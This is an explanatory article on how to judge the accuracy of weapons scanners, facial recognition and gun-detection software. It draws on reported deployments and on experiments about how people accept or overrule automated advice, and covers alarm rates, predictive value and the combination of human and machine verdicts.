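At schools and hospitals with walk-through scanners, guards' work grows quickly as the alarm rate rises. Evolv, an American company, makes a scanner that uses electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects people carry. Evolv's sales brochure *Supporting Safer Environments for Patients, Staff, and Visitors* claims that a two-lane model can screen up to 4,000 people an hour, depending on the sensitivity setting and on how staff resolve alarms. In a case study of Lee Health, a hospital operator, Evolv says it takes 44 seconds to clear someone in secondary screening. At 4,000 people an hour, clearing alarms would take three guards if 5 percent of people set one off, and 15 guards if 30 percent did. The screening rate and the clearance time both come from Evolv, and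 a site with a 30 percent alarm rate would probably never reach 4,000 people an hour.

### Why accuracy misleads, and what to ask for

Accuracy is the share of all items that the machine labels correctly. When threats are rare, nearly all items are harmless, so accuracy mostly measures how often the machine labels harmless items correctly. A machine that never raised an alarm would miss every threat and still be 99.9 percent accurate, compared with 95 percent for the machine in the example.

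"Accuracy" sometimes means two rates that happen to be equal. In a University of Texas lecture on computer security, an intrusion detector with 90 percent accuracy flags 90 percent of attacks and 10 percent of valid connections. If 1 percent of traffic is attacks, about 92 percent of its alarms are false. But a detector that missed every attack and flagged 9 percent of valid connections would also label 90 percent of the traffic correctly.

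A buyer or commander should instead ask for four numbers:

- the hit rate, for each type of threat that matters
- the false alarm rate at the same threshold
- the expected prevalence
- the number of items per hour

Together these four figures give the positive predictive value, the number of misses and the time available for each alarm. The vendor can supply the first two figures from tests, preferably on items and in conditions like the buyer's own. The other two depend on where the buyer will use the machine. Prevalence is usually the hardest to estimate, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation for several plausible values. If the alarms are worth acting on only at the highest value, the case for the machine depends on prevalence being that high.

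### Facial recognition

British police publish unusually detailed figures for live facial recognition, which compares faces in a camera feed with a watchlist. The "threat" here is a person on the list. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from London's Metropolitan Police in 2024–25 were correct, a positive predictive value of 99.5 percent. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the cameras scanned more than three million faces, so the ten false alarms give a rate of 0.0003 percent per face scanned.

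A rate that low can make alarms reliable even when few passers-by are on the list, but it doesn't guarantee this. In a pilot in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026, cameras scanned over 470,000 people and raised one false alarm, and police made more than 170 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. But when the British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London railway stations, there was one false alarm and no correct alerts, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a campaign group's summary of a newspaper report.

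The false alarm rates are close, at roughly one in 470,000 and one in 330,000, and two false alarms are too few to show a real difference. But nearly all of Croydon's alerts were apparently correct, while the stations' only alert was wrong. The counts don't show whether almost nobody on the watchlist walked past the station cameras or whether some did and the software missed them. The station figures are interim, since Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026) reports that the trial now includes Underground stations and will run until November.

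Police and campaigners have long argued over which denominator to use for the false alarm rate. At Oxford Circus in February 2020, the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and the system raised seven false alarms and one correct alert. The false alarms were 0.08 percent of the faces but 88 percent of the alerts. Big Brother Watch (2023) objects that the Metropolitan Police used the first measure and so made the system look more accurate than it was. The first measure does describe the risk to a passer-by who isn't on the watchlist, but the group is right that the second is the one that matters for an officer deciding whether to stop someone.

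Publishing the raw counts lets readers calculate both. The British government's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* gives the number of faces scanned, the size of the watchlist, the threshold, and the number of correct and incorrect alerts for each deployment. At the port of Holyhead, one camera scanned 2,038 faces over three days and raised no alerts. The table has no column for misses, because the police don't know who on the watchlist walked past unrecognised. They could estimate the hit rate by adding volunteers to the watchlist and sending them past the camera.

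### Weapons scanners in Baltimore and New York

Twenty-seven Baltimore city high schools have Evolv scanners. School officials told a city committee that roughly 30 percent of the 14,000 entries each morning trigger an alert, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools has city*. Nearly all the alerts come from items such as laptops, cans and drink containers. The scanners detected no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one.

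Thirty percent of 14,000 is 4,200 alerts a morning, or about 156 per school. If most pupils arrive within half an hour, each school gets an alert about every 12 seconds. At 44 seconds per alert, the figure Evolv reports for Lee Health, each school would need four people to keep up. Since almost none of the alerts involved a weapon, the false alarm rate is also about 30 percent, and the positive predictive value is close to zero.

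We can learn very little about the hit rate from these figures. The number of weapons found depends on the prevalence multiplied by the hit rate, and Baltimore's record limits only that product. At 14,000 entries a day, a 180-day school year would have about 2.5 million entries. When something doesn't happen in n independent trials, 3/n is a rough upper limit on its probability, at 95 percent confidence. So in the year without finds, the chance that an entry would involve a weapon that the scanner flagged and the staff then found was at most about 1 in 840,000. The staff may have found nothing because pupils brought almost no weapons to school, or because they brought some and either the scanners didn't flag them or the staff saw a laptop and looked no further.

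The district's chief of staff told the committee that the scanners seemed to be acting as a deterrent. They may be, but the record would look the same if pupils had never intended to bring a weapon. To test deterrence, the district would need to know how many weapons were found in its schools by other means, before and after it installed the scanners. Covert tests with imitation weapons would measure the hit rate more directly. Searching a random sample of unflagged pupils would be less useful, because weapons are so rare that the sample would have to be enormous.

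Other sites show that a scanner can miss weapons even while raising many false alarms. In a 2024 complaint, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Evolv's scanner failed to detect a seven-inch knife later used to stab a student. School officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50 percent, double the earlier rate according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. Neither source gives an estimate of how many more knives the higher setting would catch, so it's impossible to tell whether it improved detection much. The settlement forbids Evolv to misrepresent its detection or false alarm rates.

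What counts as a threat can change the positive predictive value more than any setting. For *NYC Has Tried AI Weapons Scanners Before* (2024), Hell Gate obtained records of a seven-month trial of Evolv scanners at Jacobi hospital in the Bronx. In 2022, the scanners checked 194,000 people and raised about 51,000 alarms. Around 43,800 were false, and 7,027 were for law enforcement officers, who were presumably carrying their service weapons. The remaining 295 alarms led to 24 guns, 139 knives and 132 other potential threats. If any weapon counts, 14 percent of the alarms were real. If the officers' weapons don't count, the share falls to 0.6 percent, and if only guns carried by other people count, it falls to about one alarm in 2,100.

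The scanners had a much lower alarm rate in a 2024 New York subway trial than at Jacobi. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans, or about 4 percent, along with 12 knives and no guns. The police declined to say whether the knives were illegal blades or permitted tools, so the share of alarms that were real could be anywhere from 0 to 9 percent. Much of the difference from Jacobi could be due to Evolv's sensitivity settings or to what people carry into a hospital, but nobody has published the setting used at Jacobi.

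### What the ZeroEyes alerts leave out

ZeroEyes, another American company, runs software that looks for guns in video from existing security cameras. When the software finds a possible gun, it sends an image to the company's operations centre, where staff decide whether to alert the client and the police. An executive told KTNV, a Las Vegas television station, that the company had sent about 4,000 alerts to clients so far in 2026, and that more than 160 of them had led to police apprehensions.

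The 4,000 alerts are only those that went out after staff had reviewed the images, so 160 divided by 4,000, or 4 percent, is not the software's positive predictive value. If staff had dismissed nine out of ten detections, the software would have raised 40,000 alarms; if they had dismissed half, 8,000. Without knowing how many alarms the software raised, nobody outside the company can work out how often it was right or how much work it made for the reviewers.

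The 160 apprehensions don't measure real threats either. According to KTNV, an apprehension doesn't necessarily mean an arrest, so police may have stopped someone who turned out to be harmless. Other alerts may have been for real guns but not led to an apprehension, for instance because the person had left before police arrived or was carrying the gun lawfully. The share of correct alerts could therefore be above or below 4 percent.

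It isn't clear that all 4,000 alerts were meant as reports of guns. A security worker at a Las Vegas school told KTNV that ZeroEyes also notifies his team about "somewhat suspicious" things, and by April 2026 the company had added knife detection. In January, ZeroEyes (2026) reported more than 1,000 confirmed gun detections since 2023, far fewer than the alerts it later reported for part of a single year. Unless detections rose very sharply, many of those alerts were probably not confirmed guns. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* reports that, according to the company, the more than 1,000 confirmed detections included fake guns.

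The figures also leave out misses, and for camera systems it isn't obvious what should count as one. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed another student. Gun detection software from a different company, Omnilert, was running on the school's cameras but raised no alarm. Omnilert told Undark that the student had not held the gun within view of a camera running the software. A hit rate based only on guns visible to those cameras would exclude the shooting, although the school would surely count it as a miss. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that gun detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that their real-world performance is still unknown.

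## Does adding a human check improve the result?

Suppose a reviewer checks every alarm from the machine that screened 100,000 items, 100 of them threats. She accepts 90 percent of the real alarms and 5 percent of the false ones. False alarms fall from 4,995 to about 250, and about a quarter of the remaining alarms are real, compared with 1.9 percent before. But she dismisses nine or ten real threats, so misses rise from 5 to 14 or 15.

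The review removes about 500 false alarms for every threat it misses, so it is worthwhile only if a miss does less than 500 times as much harm as a false alarm. In the earlier airport example, missing an explosive did 5,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, so this reviewer would do more harm than good, and staff should search every flagged bag. A more cautious reviewer with the same sensitivity, a d′ of 2.9, could help. She could accept 99.5 percent of the real alarms if she also accepted 36 percent of the false ones, which would remove about 6,700 false alarms for every threat missed.

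Raising the machine's threshold would also reduce false alarms, and it requires no extra staff. But at a threshold high enough to cut false alarms to 250 without a reviewer, the machine would miss 31 or 32 threats, more than twice as many as the machine and reviewer miss together. The original reviewer is therefore useful where staff can handle no more than 250 false alarms.

### "Both must say threat" and "either may say threat"

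When a person reviews only the alarms, an item counts as a threat only if both the machine and the person say so. The opposite rule is that either may say threat. The machine's alarms then stand, and the person checks the items that the machine has passed. If the two make their errors independently, the rates for each rule follow from their separate hit rates (H₁ and H₂) and false alarm rates (F₁ and F₂):

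both: hit rate = H₁ × H₂, false alarm rate = F₁ × F₂

either: hit rate = 1 − (1 − H₁)(1 − H₂), false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)

The table applies these rules to the 100,000 items, assuming the reviewer flags 90 percent of threats and 5 percent of harmless items regardless of the machine's verdict.

| | Average misses | False alarms | Items the person views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 5 | 4,995 | 0 |
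| Both must say threat | 14.5 | 250 | 5,090 |
| Either may say threat | 0.5 | 9,740 | 94,910 |

The same two observers can miss one threat in 200 or one in seven, depending on the rule for combining their decisions. An instruction to add a human check is incomplete unless it specifies that rule.

### The most that two observers can achieve

Both rules use only a yes or no from each observer, which discards information about how strong the evidence was. An ideal team would combine the evidence itself. Suppose each observer's evidence follows the usual bell curves, with a standard deviation of 1. The best method is to multiply each observer's evidence by that observer's d′ and add the results, so that the better observer counts for more. In this weighted sum, the centres for threats and harmless items lie d′₁² + d′₂² apart. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the sum is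 the square root of the same quantity. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives

team d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

Two observers who each have a d′ of 2.0 can therefore reach a combined d′ of at most √8, or 2.83. A weak partner adds little to a strong one. Pairing an observer at 2.0 with one at 4.0 gives at most 4.47. The machine and the reviewer in the example have d′ values of 3.3 and 2.9, so together they can reach at most 4.4. The "both" rule and the "either" rule each reach about 3.9.

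This ceiling assumes that the harmless items that mislead the machine are no more likely than others to mislead the person, and likewise for threats. In practice, a bag that is cluttered for the software is usually cluttered for the screener too. If two observers are equally sensitive and the random variation in their evidence has a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

team d′ = d′ × √[2 / (1 + ρ)]

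With a correlation of 0.5, two observers who each have a d′ of 2.0 reach a combined d′ of at most 2.31, compared with 2.83 if they were uncorrelated. With a correlation of 1, they stay at 2.0, so the second observer adds nothing. If one observer is better than the other, the benefit disappears at a lower correlation, equal to the weaker d′ divided by the stronger. For d′ values of 1.8 and 2.6, that is about 0.7.

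### The rules applied to real bags

The verdicts on the 33,819 airport images studied by Huang and colleagues allow a test of these rules. With the expert's judgment as the standard, they give the following rates:

| | Share of prohibited items flagged | Share of harmless bags flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 96.1% | 19.7% |
| Inspectors alone | 90.3% | 4.9% |
| Both must say threat | 86.3% | 1.9% |
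| Either may say threat | 100% | 22.6% |

The paper reports a hit rate of 96.1 percent for the "both" rule because it miscounts the 840 cleared bags. The inspectors, like the reviewer in the example, accepted 90 percent of the software's real alarms, but they also accepted 10 percent of its false alarms.

If their errors had been independent, the software and the inspectors would both have flagged about 241 of the 25,192 harmless bags (0.96 percent). They both flagged 479, about twice as many, perhaps because some harmless objects looked like power banks to both. This overlap makes their agreement weaker evidence of a threat. Sensitivity (d′) was 3.0 for the inspectors alone and 2.6 for the software alone, and requiring both to flag a bag raises it to 3.2. With independent errors, that rule would have given 3.5, and the ideal combination would have reached 3.9.

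The "either" rule scored 100 percent, but it could not have scored lower, because the paper counts all 19,495 bags that both the inspectors and the software passed as correctly cleared. Its table lists seven of the eight possible combinations of the expert's judgment and the two verdicts, leaving out prohibited items that both passed. If the inspectors and the software had erred independently, about 33 prohibited items would have got past both, and more if their errors overlapped. The expert may have found none, but the expert also worked from the X-ray images, so all three would have missed any item that didn't show up in them.

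Thirty-three extra misses would hardly change the other rates in the table. A bigger problem is that most of the prohibited items were power banks. For about every five needless searches it avoids, the "both" rule lets through one item that the software had caught. That trade-off may be acceptable for power banks but would be hard to defend for explosives.

Huang and colleagues calculated the labour savings but did not test them in a trial. Inspectors would view 13,240 of the 33,819 images under the "both" rule and 20,579 under the "either" rule, which would cut their total time by about 60 and 39 percent respectively. The paper also reports that the average time per image falls from 21.2 seconds to 6.0 and 8.1, but those averages count an image twice if both the software and an inspector viewed it. Under the paper's assumptions, inspectors would still spend about 21 seconds on each image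 they viewed.

The inspectors also never saw the software's labels. Laboratory experiments show what happens when people do.

### Assisted people compared with the machine alone

In most of these experiments, people are more accurate with a good machine's help, but still less accurate than the machine alone. The same result can therefore be evidence for adding software to a human checkpoint and against adding a human to an automated one.

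Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, asked 80 students in Tel Aviv to act as quality inspectors. Each picture showed vertical bars, and the students used the bars' length to decide whether a product was faulty. Half of the products were faulty. The students first judged 60 pictures alone, then trained with an aid, and then judged 200 pictures with its help. One second after each picture appeared, the aid displayed a red bar for "sort out" or a green bar for "pass". Half of the students had a good aid (d′ = 2.6), and half had a weak one (d′ = 1.05). In each group, 20 students learned after every decision whether they had been right.

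| | Students alone | Aid alone | Students with aid, no feedback | Students with aid and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good aid | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Weak aid | 1.8 | 1.05 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Without feedback, the students with the good aid did not do significantly better than students working alone. They would have done much better by copying all of the aid's labels. If the aid's errors were independent of the students' errors, an ideal user who saw only its red or green bar would have reached about 2.8. Feedback brought the students close to the aid's level but not above it.

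The weak aid made the students worse, and feedback didn't help. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that these students relied on it too much and should have ignored it, but this isn't clear. Even a weak aid contains some information, and if its errors were independent, an ideal user could have reached about 2.0 by lowering her threshold about half a standard deviation after a red bar and raising it by as much after a green one. The students' average shifts were between 0.2 and 0.6, so they don't seem to have given the labels far too much weight. Tiredness may explain part of the drop, since everyone worked with the aid last and no group continued alone for comparison.

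A face-matching study used more realistic images and included control groups. At an automated passport gate, software compares a traveller's face with the passport photo, and a border officer oversees its decisions. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reproduced the basic judgment in five online experiments, with about 40 to 50 people in each condition. Participants saw two photos and decided whether they showed the same person. They judged 84 pairs without help, then another 84 with a simulated system's answer on the screen. The control groups judged both sets without help, and their accuracy didn't change.

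The simulated system was based on a real algorithm that had classified all 168 pairs correctly. Carragher and Hancock reversed some of its answers to study how people handle mistakes. In most conditions, they reversed the answers for the pairs closest to the algorithm's decision threshold. In a follow-up, *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024), Carragher, Sturman and Hancock used a different set of faces and tested 160 Americans on 40 pairs alone and 40 with help.

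| System | People alone | People with system | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: label only | 75.5% | 83.5% | 97.6% |
| 2022: label and similarity score | 76.2% | 86.6% | 97.6% |
| 2022: less accurate, people told how accurate | 76.6% | 84.0% | 92.9% |
| 2022: less accurate, people not told | 74.3% | 81.2% | 92.9% |
| 2022: wrong on the easiest pairs | 75.3% | 82.9% | 90.5% |
| 2022: wrong on the hardest pairs | 76.5% | 83.1% | 90.5% |
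| 2024: label only | 82.2% | 91.3% | 95.0% |

People improved by seven to ten points in every condition but still did worse than the system. The gain from the similarity score over the label alone was not statistically significant, although the score should have helped by giving people some of the information about strength of evidence that the ideal combination needs. Telling people how accurate the system was made no clear difference either.

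Two other groups used a system that was right on only 54.8 percent of pairs, little better than guessing. Their accuracy was about the same as without it, even in the group that knew only that the system would be right on "most" pairs. So people didn't follow the labels blindly and seem to have noticed that this system was poor.

Most of these participants were members of the public, who may have taken less care than professionals would. But experience doesn't guarantee skill at matching faces. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) found that passport officers were no more accurate than students. When the officers compared photos with people standing in front of them, they accepted 14 percent of the photos that showed someone else.

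### How far from ideal

Jason McCarley and colleagues have compared aided performance with statistical models of how two observers might combine their judgments, from the ideal weighting of evidence to much cruder strategies. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2022) had participants look for knives in coloured X-ray images of bags, with and without an aid that was right 93 percent of the time. Across three experiments, they varied when the aid's answer appeared, how certain participants could be about what the target looked like, and how common knives were. None of these changes made much difference. Performance was closest to the least efficient model they tested, in which a person follows the aid on a random half of the images and ignores it on the rest.

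In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) ran a similar analysis on the five face-matching experiments from 2022 and again found that the least efficient models fitted best. The table above shows roughly why. Someone who followed the system on a random half of the pairs would score midway between their own accuracy and the system's. Aided scores in the six conditions from 2022 ranged from that midpoint to about three points below it. The 2024 participants did somewhat better, scoring 91.3 percent against a midpoint of 88.6.

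The comparison establishes that people with a good aid leave most of the possible benefit unused. It doesn't establish that they decide at random whether to follow the labels. Many strategies produce the same average, and people followed the labels more on difficult pairs, which they would not do if they were deciding at random. The half-and-half model also fails for the system that was barely better than guessing. It predicts about 64 percent for the group that knew the system's accuracy, but that group scored 74 percent.

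### Why people fall short

Most of the errors that remain after a human check come from people overruling correct labels. In the first face-matching experiment, the system was wrong on two of the 84 pairs, but the average participant gave about 14 wrong answers. At least 12 of those must have replaced a correct label with a wrong one, even though Carragher and Hancock had truthfully told participants that the system was right 97.6 percent of the time.

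People also fail to catch wrong labels, even on pairs they would probably have judged correctly without help. In the 2024 experiment, participants who saw the pairs chosen as system errors judged 78 percent correctly when there was no label, but only about 55 percent when the label was wrong. The condition with errors on the easiest pairs should have been the most favourable for human oversight, because people working alone were at least 89 percent accurate on each of those pairs. Accuracy on them still fell when the label was wrong, although Carragher and Hancock had predicted that participants would correct such obvious errors and so beat the system.

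In the 2024 results, the system made two errors in 40 pairs. The average participant corrected roughly 1.1 of them but overruled about 2.6 correct labels, and so finished with about 3.5 errors instead of two.

People have more trouble correcting a system's errors when they tend to make the same ones. In the 2022 experiments, the photo pairs that people found difficult when working alone tended to be pairs on which the real algorithm was also less certain. Human accuracy had a correlation of 0.56 with the algorithm's similarity score for photos of the same person. For photos of different people, where a higher score points toward the wrong answer, the correlation was −0.27. An officer checking the system for mistakes will therefore tend to face the cases that she also finds hardest.

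People mostly don't know how good they are at the task, which they would need to know to decide when to overrule the system. In the 2024 experiment, participants' confidence in their ability was not significantly related to how well they did, whether they rated it before or after the unaided task. They also underestimated themselves, although researchers have often blamed overconfidence when people reject good advice. After the unaided pairs, they guessed on average that they had scored 64 percent, when they had scored 82. They estimated that the system would score 88 percent, though they knew the stated figure was 95. Even by their own estimates, they should have followed nearly every label.

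Overconfidence didn't explain Wiczorek and Meyer's results either, since students' confidence in their own judgment didn't predict how much they used the aid. Trust in the aid modestly predicted how much they relied on its green bars. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people see the task as teamwork and feel they ought to contribute, which would lead them to accept some bad advice and reject some good advice. They point to an earlier study in which experts took about 20 percent of the advice novices gave them, and even novices took no more than 40 percent of the advice they received. The explanation is plausible, but their own experiment didn't test it.

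Most of the 2024 participants seem to have expected to make the result worse. Before the aided pairs, 127 of the 160 predicted that they would score below 95 percent with the system's help, and only 12 predicted that they would score above it. The experiment doesn't explain why they made the result worse despite expecting to. Perhaps they felt that agreeing with every label would mean not doing the task.

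The 130 participants who said they trusted the system gained more from it than the 30 who didn't, but they also accepted more of its mistakes. They correctly judged an average of 1.06 of the two pairs the system had labelled wrongly, compared with 1.33 among those who distrusted it. More trust alone would not solve the problem, because people who trusted the system completely would correct none of its mistakes and would all score exactly 95 percent.

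### When a human check does help

If all errors are equally harmful, a person improves on the machine only if she corrects more labels than she spoils:

share of labels that are wrong × share of those she corrects > share of labels that are right × share of those she overrules

In the 2024 experiment, 5 percent of labels were wrong. Participants corrected about 55 percent of these, but they also overruled about 6.8 percent of the correct labels, and anything above 2.9 percent made the overall result less accurate. If the system were 99 percent accurate and people caught the same share of its errors, they could overrule only about one correct label in 180 before making the result worse. As the system becomes more accurate, people have to be more selective about overruling it to improve the result.

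Of the 160 participants, 37 beat the system, and 15 of those made no mistakes. The 37 had been somewhat better than average at matching faces without the system, and people who trusted the system tended to do better with it. Carragher and colleagues suggest that employers could select staff who have both this ability and trust in the system. However, the system made only two errors for participants to correct, so some of the 37 were probably lucky. A longer test would show whether the same people succeed consistently.

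A human check can be worthwhile even when it lowers overall accuracy, if some errors are more harmful than others. A reviewer who clears thousands of false alarms but also dismisses a few real threats may be useful at a school gate where laptops cause almost every alarm. Having a reviewer check the items the AI passed may be useful where a single miss would be a disaster and staff can handle more alarms. The rule for combining the human and AI verdicts has to reduce whichever error is more harmful.

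The person's judgment also contributes more if she forms it without seeing the machine's. Carragher and Hancock cite earlier face-recognition studies in which a weighted average of separate human and algorithm judgments was more accurate than either alone. Averaging also means the person doesn't have to weigh the two judgments herself, which people do badly. But the gain in accuracy depends on the person and the algorithm making different errors, and Carragher and Hancock note that the person would need some way to stop an egregious mistake in the averaged result.

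The case for a human check is clearest for threats that the software wasn't built to find. At the airport studied by Huang and colleagues, inspectors rejected 144 bags for rare items, including knives, tools, alcohol and mercury. All the software's 13,240 alarms were for five common categories, so it never raised one for a knife. Under the "both" rule, a bag containing a knife would pass unless the software flagged something else in it. To catch the knife, an inspector has to see the bags that the software has passed.

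## When do people accept a machine's wrong identification?

In the 2024 face-matching experiment, wrong labels cut participants' accuracy on the affected pairs from 78 to about 55 percent. Experiments on military identification have found both larger and smaller drops. In one study, Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from a machine than when it came from a human officer. These results seem to conflict partly because participants had different ways to check the advice and partly because the researchers measured different things.

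### Random advice about a remembered image

The robot in the missile simulation by Holbrook and colleagues couldn't analyse images, though it told participants that it could. It also told them that it sometimes made mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. It disagreed with half of each participant's answers, regardless of which were right. The participants were 135 students in a laboratory and, in a second experiment, 423 American adults online. Each judged 12 targets from memory of an enemy or ally symbol they had seen for less than a second. They never learned during the task whether they or the robot had been right.

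To make the decisions feel serious, the researchers first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so never firing wasn't a safe choice.

| | Students in the laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Right before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed their answer when it agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
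| Reversed their answer when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Right after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot's disagreement lowered accuracy by 18 points in the laboratory and 24 points online. The robot disagreed on only half the targets, so the loss over the whole task was about half as large. Chance can't explain the effect of disagreement on reversals. In log-odds, where zero means no effect, the 95 percent confidence interval was 4.4 to 6.2 in the laboratory and 5.7 to 7.6 online.

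Participants kept some sense of when they had been guessing. The laboratory figures imply that, when contradicted, they abandoned 53 percent of their right answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones. The online figures may exaggerate the fall in accuracy, with only 41 percent of final answers reported as right. If people had abandoned right and wrong answers equally often, 45 percent would have been right. Accuracy should have been higher than that because, according to the paper's own model, people kept right answers more often than wrong ones.

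People were more likely to reverse their answer when they were unsure of it. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of about 66, compared with about 49 for those who reversed. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became 16 points more confident, although its agreement gave no information about whether they were right.

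The robot's physical presence and appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than one projected on a screen. Online, 65 percent of participants reversed their decisions when contradicted by a plain machine that displayed its answers in a text box, compared with 68 percent for an animated humanoid. The effect is therefore unlikely to depend on the robot having a face, and may well apply to a label on a screen.

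When the robot disagreed with them, participants changed their answer more readily from "enemy" to "civilian" than from "civilian" to "enemy". Holbrook and colleagues report this difference only as a model estimate, of 0.49 in log-odds in the laboratory (95 percent interval 0.16 to 0.81) and 0.45 online (0.27 to 0.63), or roughly ten percentage points. For the decision to fire, the difference was nearly 20 points. Because the robot was more persuasive when it wrongly called an enemy a civilian than when it wrongly called a civilian an enemy, its bad advice would tend to cause more misses than false alarms. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. Software that only proposes targets gives the less persuasive kind of advice, that someone is an enemy, but the students still accepted such advice about half the time.

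Holbrook and colleagues describe participants' deference to the robot as overtrust, because its advice was worthless and participants might have guessed this from how often it disagreed with them. But 12 targets gave them little evidence of the robot's accuracy. Even a robot that was right 80 percent of the time would have disagreed at least six times with about a quarter of participants who were themselves right 72 percent of the time. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. If those ratings had been correct, following the robot would have been sensible.

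The researchers had also used pilot tests to make the task hard enough that people weren't certain, but not so hard that it was hopeless. The experiment is strong evidence that people defer to a machine of unknown accuracy when they can't check its answer. It is weaker evidence of automation bias, in which people accept advice that the available evidence should have led them to reject.

### Does knowing about AI help?

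People have more to check when they identify an aircraft from its wings and tail than when they rely on their memory of a symbol. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the aircraft task to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Australia, China, Japan, South Korea, Britain, France, Sweden and Russia. The samples represented each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

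Participants practised on five pictures, with no time limit and immediate feedback. They then judged ten more under time pressure and usually received advice after each answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

People switched their answer in 23 percent of the trials with advice. The advice was random, so it contradicted about half of their answers. If almost nobody switched when the advice agreed with them, people switched in about 46 percent of disagreements. That is lower than the rates in the missile simulation, but high for advice that was wrong half the time.

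Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to overestimate both AI and their understanding of it, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. This pattern resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own competence. The study's index of AI background combined quiz questions, familiarity with the subject, and experience of programming and using AI applications. The predicted chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 percent at the bottom of the index, rose to 25 percent, and fell to 16 percent at the top.

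Both the rise and the fall were statistically significant, but the fall is based on relatively few people. Based on the published estimates, the fitted curve peaks at about 0.42 on the index, while three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly. The raw averages peak earlier, near the middle of the sample, so the paper provides stronger evidence that the relationship is curved than it does for where the curve peaks.

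A more basic problem is that the switching rate counts changes from wrong answers to right ones together with changes from right to wrong. A 20 percent switching rate also doesn't amount to algorithm aversion just because other people switched 25 percent of the time. The paper's appendix comes closer to measuring judgment by looking only at switches that made a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of these switches that were improvements rose from about 50 percent at low levels of AI background to nearly 70 percent at high levels. This is the best sign in the study that knowledge of AI helps people tell good advice from bad.

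Less skilled participants also switched more often after AI advice. Those who got none of the practice pictures right switched more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got all five right. But the average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, barely better than guessing. Most participants therefore had little accuracy to lose by following random advice, unlike the students in the missile simulation, who began at 72 percent accuracy.

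Other influences were smaller. People switched their answers after AI advice 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds, where one of the three features was hidden. Describing the AI as well tested raised the switching rate by 1.7 points on average, but had almost no effect on people with low general trust in AI.

### West Point cadets and other young adults

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets, 45 percent of those they invited. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table shows how often each group switched.

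| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Cadets switched about half as often as the public and paid much more attention to how well tested the adviser was. Neither group responded significantly differently to AI and human advisers. The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates of 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public, about twice the rates in its text, with no explanation for the difference. The comparisons between groups are therefore more trustworthy than the rates.

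Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' attention to testing as well-calibrated trust. In this experiment, though, the adviser described as well-tested was wrong as often as the other one, so the description was uninformative. In the field, paying attention to testing helps only if the description is true.

In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, the public switched to a wrong answer in 143 of 1,592 trials (9.0 percent) and the cadets in 20 of 516 (3.9 percent). Nobody could make this mistake in about half of those trials, because the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 18.2 percent for the public (95 percent interval 15.0 to 21.3) and 8.3 percent for cadets (4.4 to 12.1), after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

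Those trials still include some where the AI agreed with a wrong answer the person had already chosen. If people were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, wrong advice reduced the public's right answers by about a third and the cadets' by about a tenth. This large gap is in the same direction as the published one.

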